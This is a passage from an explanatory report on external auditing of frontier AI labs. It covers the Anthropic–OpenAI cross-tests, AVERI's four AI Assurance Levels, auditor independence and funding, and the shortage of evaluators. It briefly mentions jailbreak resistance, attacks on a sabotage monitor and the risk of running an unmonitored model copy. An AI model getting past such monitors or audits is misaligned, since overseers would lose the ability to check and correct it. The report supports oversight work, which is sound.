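Companies can also review each other. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models at least as well aligned as its own, but saw some worrying behaviour in two others, especially involving misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models did well at following the right instructions when some conflicted, but less well at resisting jailbreaks. Rivals have the necessary skills and a motive to find faults. They also share an interest in persuading the public that the industry can police itself, and would not want to show each other their trade secrets.

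### The auditing institute's proposals

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its founding idea is that AI companies should not assess their own work. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank working out how to make outside audits of the most advanced AI effective and universal.

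*Frontier AI Auditing*, published with the launch, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion rather than safety, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some documents and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
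| AAL-2 | Months | Also unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | Tampering with the auditor's monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
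| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In the sabotage example, an AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of attacks had failed to get past the monitor. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat the company's own test and check whether staff had investigated past alerts. At AAL-3, the auditor could watch alerts arrive and read what employees wrote to each other about them. The auditor would need AAL-4 to be confident that the company was not secretly running a second copy of the model without a monitor.

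Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. Apollo's work at OpenAI will also last for months, but it is too narrow to qualify. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

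The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, evaluators would mainly have to disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and avoid relying too heavily on one client. From AAL-3 upward, the company under audit could not pay for the audit.

Many experts own shares in the company they used to work for, and former staff of a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and make everyone else disclose theirs. A recent employee could still do a specific technical job under someone else's direction.

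Under these rules, auditors would have to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, so Accenture would struggle to justify leading an audit of Anthropic while promoting its products. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could count the refusal against it.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Congress created that board after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It would need new laws to have full authority.

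They did not choose a way to pay for all this, though they hoped for progress by the end of 2026. One option is for insurers to pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This might work for ordinary accidents but would work less well for the worst disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns and so has little reason to care how far the damage exceeds that amount. A levy on the whole industry or a fund run by a regulator would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to select the auditors fairly.

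AVERI has interests of its own. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presented these donors as insiders who want more accountability, and they may well be, but METR refuses such donations. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, could gain business if audits made AI easier to insure, and two of its staff helped write the proposals. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might do the audits, also helped write them. Readers can still judge the proposals on their merits, because Brundage and colleagues explain their reasoning in detail.

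### Too few reviewers

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff. If it has not grown much, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of the organisation. METR is working inside Anthropic and OpenAI at once. It has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

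Many people want to join the field. Transformer reports that applications to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. But there seems to be a shortage of people with enough experience to lead an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who have many of the technical skills and could do audits alongside their research.

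Small teams already sacrifice quality to get through their work. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, told Global Security Mag that the number of embedded evaluators should grow as models become more capable.

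### Too little attention

A company can publish a detailed plan and still get little useful criticism. Shah complained that hardly anyone outside Google DeepMind seemed to care whether its long paper was consistent or likely to work, apart from people who dismissed it without reading it because they assumed no current proposal could succeed.

This is one author's impression, and outsiders did comment on the paper. But the critics quoted in the press objected to its definition of AGI and its priorities without working through its methods. The critic in Shah's discussion relied on an AI's summary. The critic argued that it was far easier for Shah to point to the relevant passages than for a newcomer to search more than 100 pages for something that might not be there. Shah replied that the summary was sometimes wrong and sometimes missed the point, and recommended DeepMind's ten-page version.

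Both had a point. Careful criticism of a long plan takes weeks, usually earns nothing and may get no public answer, as seems to have happened to Barrett's team. A company that wanted more criticism could list the claims it most wants people to challenge, pay for good objections as it already pays for reports of software flaws, and promise to answer the strongest.

Volunteers have tried to organise criticism of alignment plans. The website AI-Plans collects these plans, invites anyone to post criticisms of them, and has held contests called "critique-a-thons". Later readers can find the objections next to each plan, and the contests give newcomers a reason to write some. But the site cannot make a company reply, and many weak objections could hide a few good ones.

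### Whether credentials are a good filter

Credentials are a poor guide to which critics are qualified in this field, much of which grew up outside universities, though they let a company choose quickly when it has time to answer only a few. Yudkowsky has no degree, yet many prominent alignment researchers say his writing influenced their decision to join the field. In 2024, METR's researchers were mostly young, but TIME judged that few people had thought as much about how to draw dangerous behaviour out of an AI.

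A company has more reason to ask for credentials when the material it shares is confidential. It needs to know that the person can understand the material and keep it safe, and an accredited auditor has professional standing to lose. Even then, a record of finding real faults is better evidence of skill than a degree. Brundage and colleagues propose checking whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and would let unaccredited people do limited technical work. Agreement would not prove that the auditors were right, since they might all make the same mistake.

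Readers can usually judge criticism of a published plan without knowing much about the critic. Elverlin ran a reading group, but anyone could check his complaint that OpenAI's 2022 plan had no dates. Anthropic could likewise see that one of its thresholds was ambiguous once readers pointed it out.
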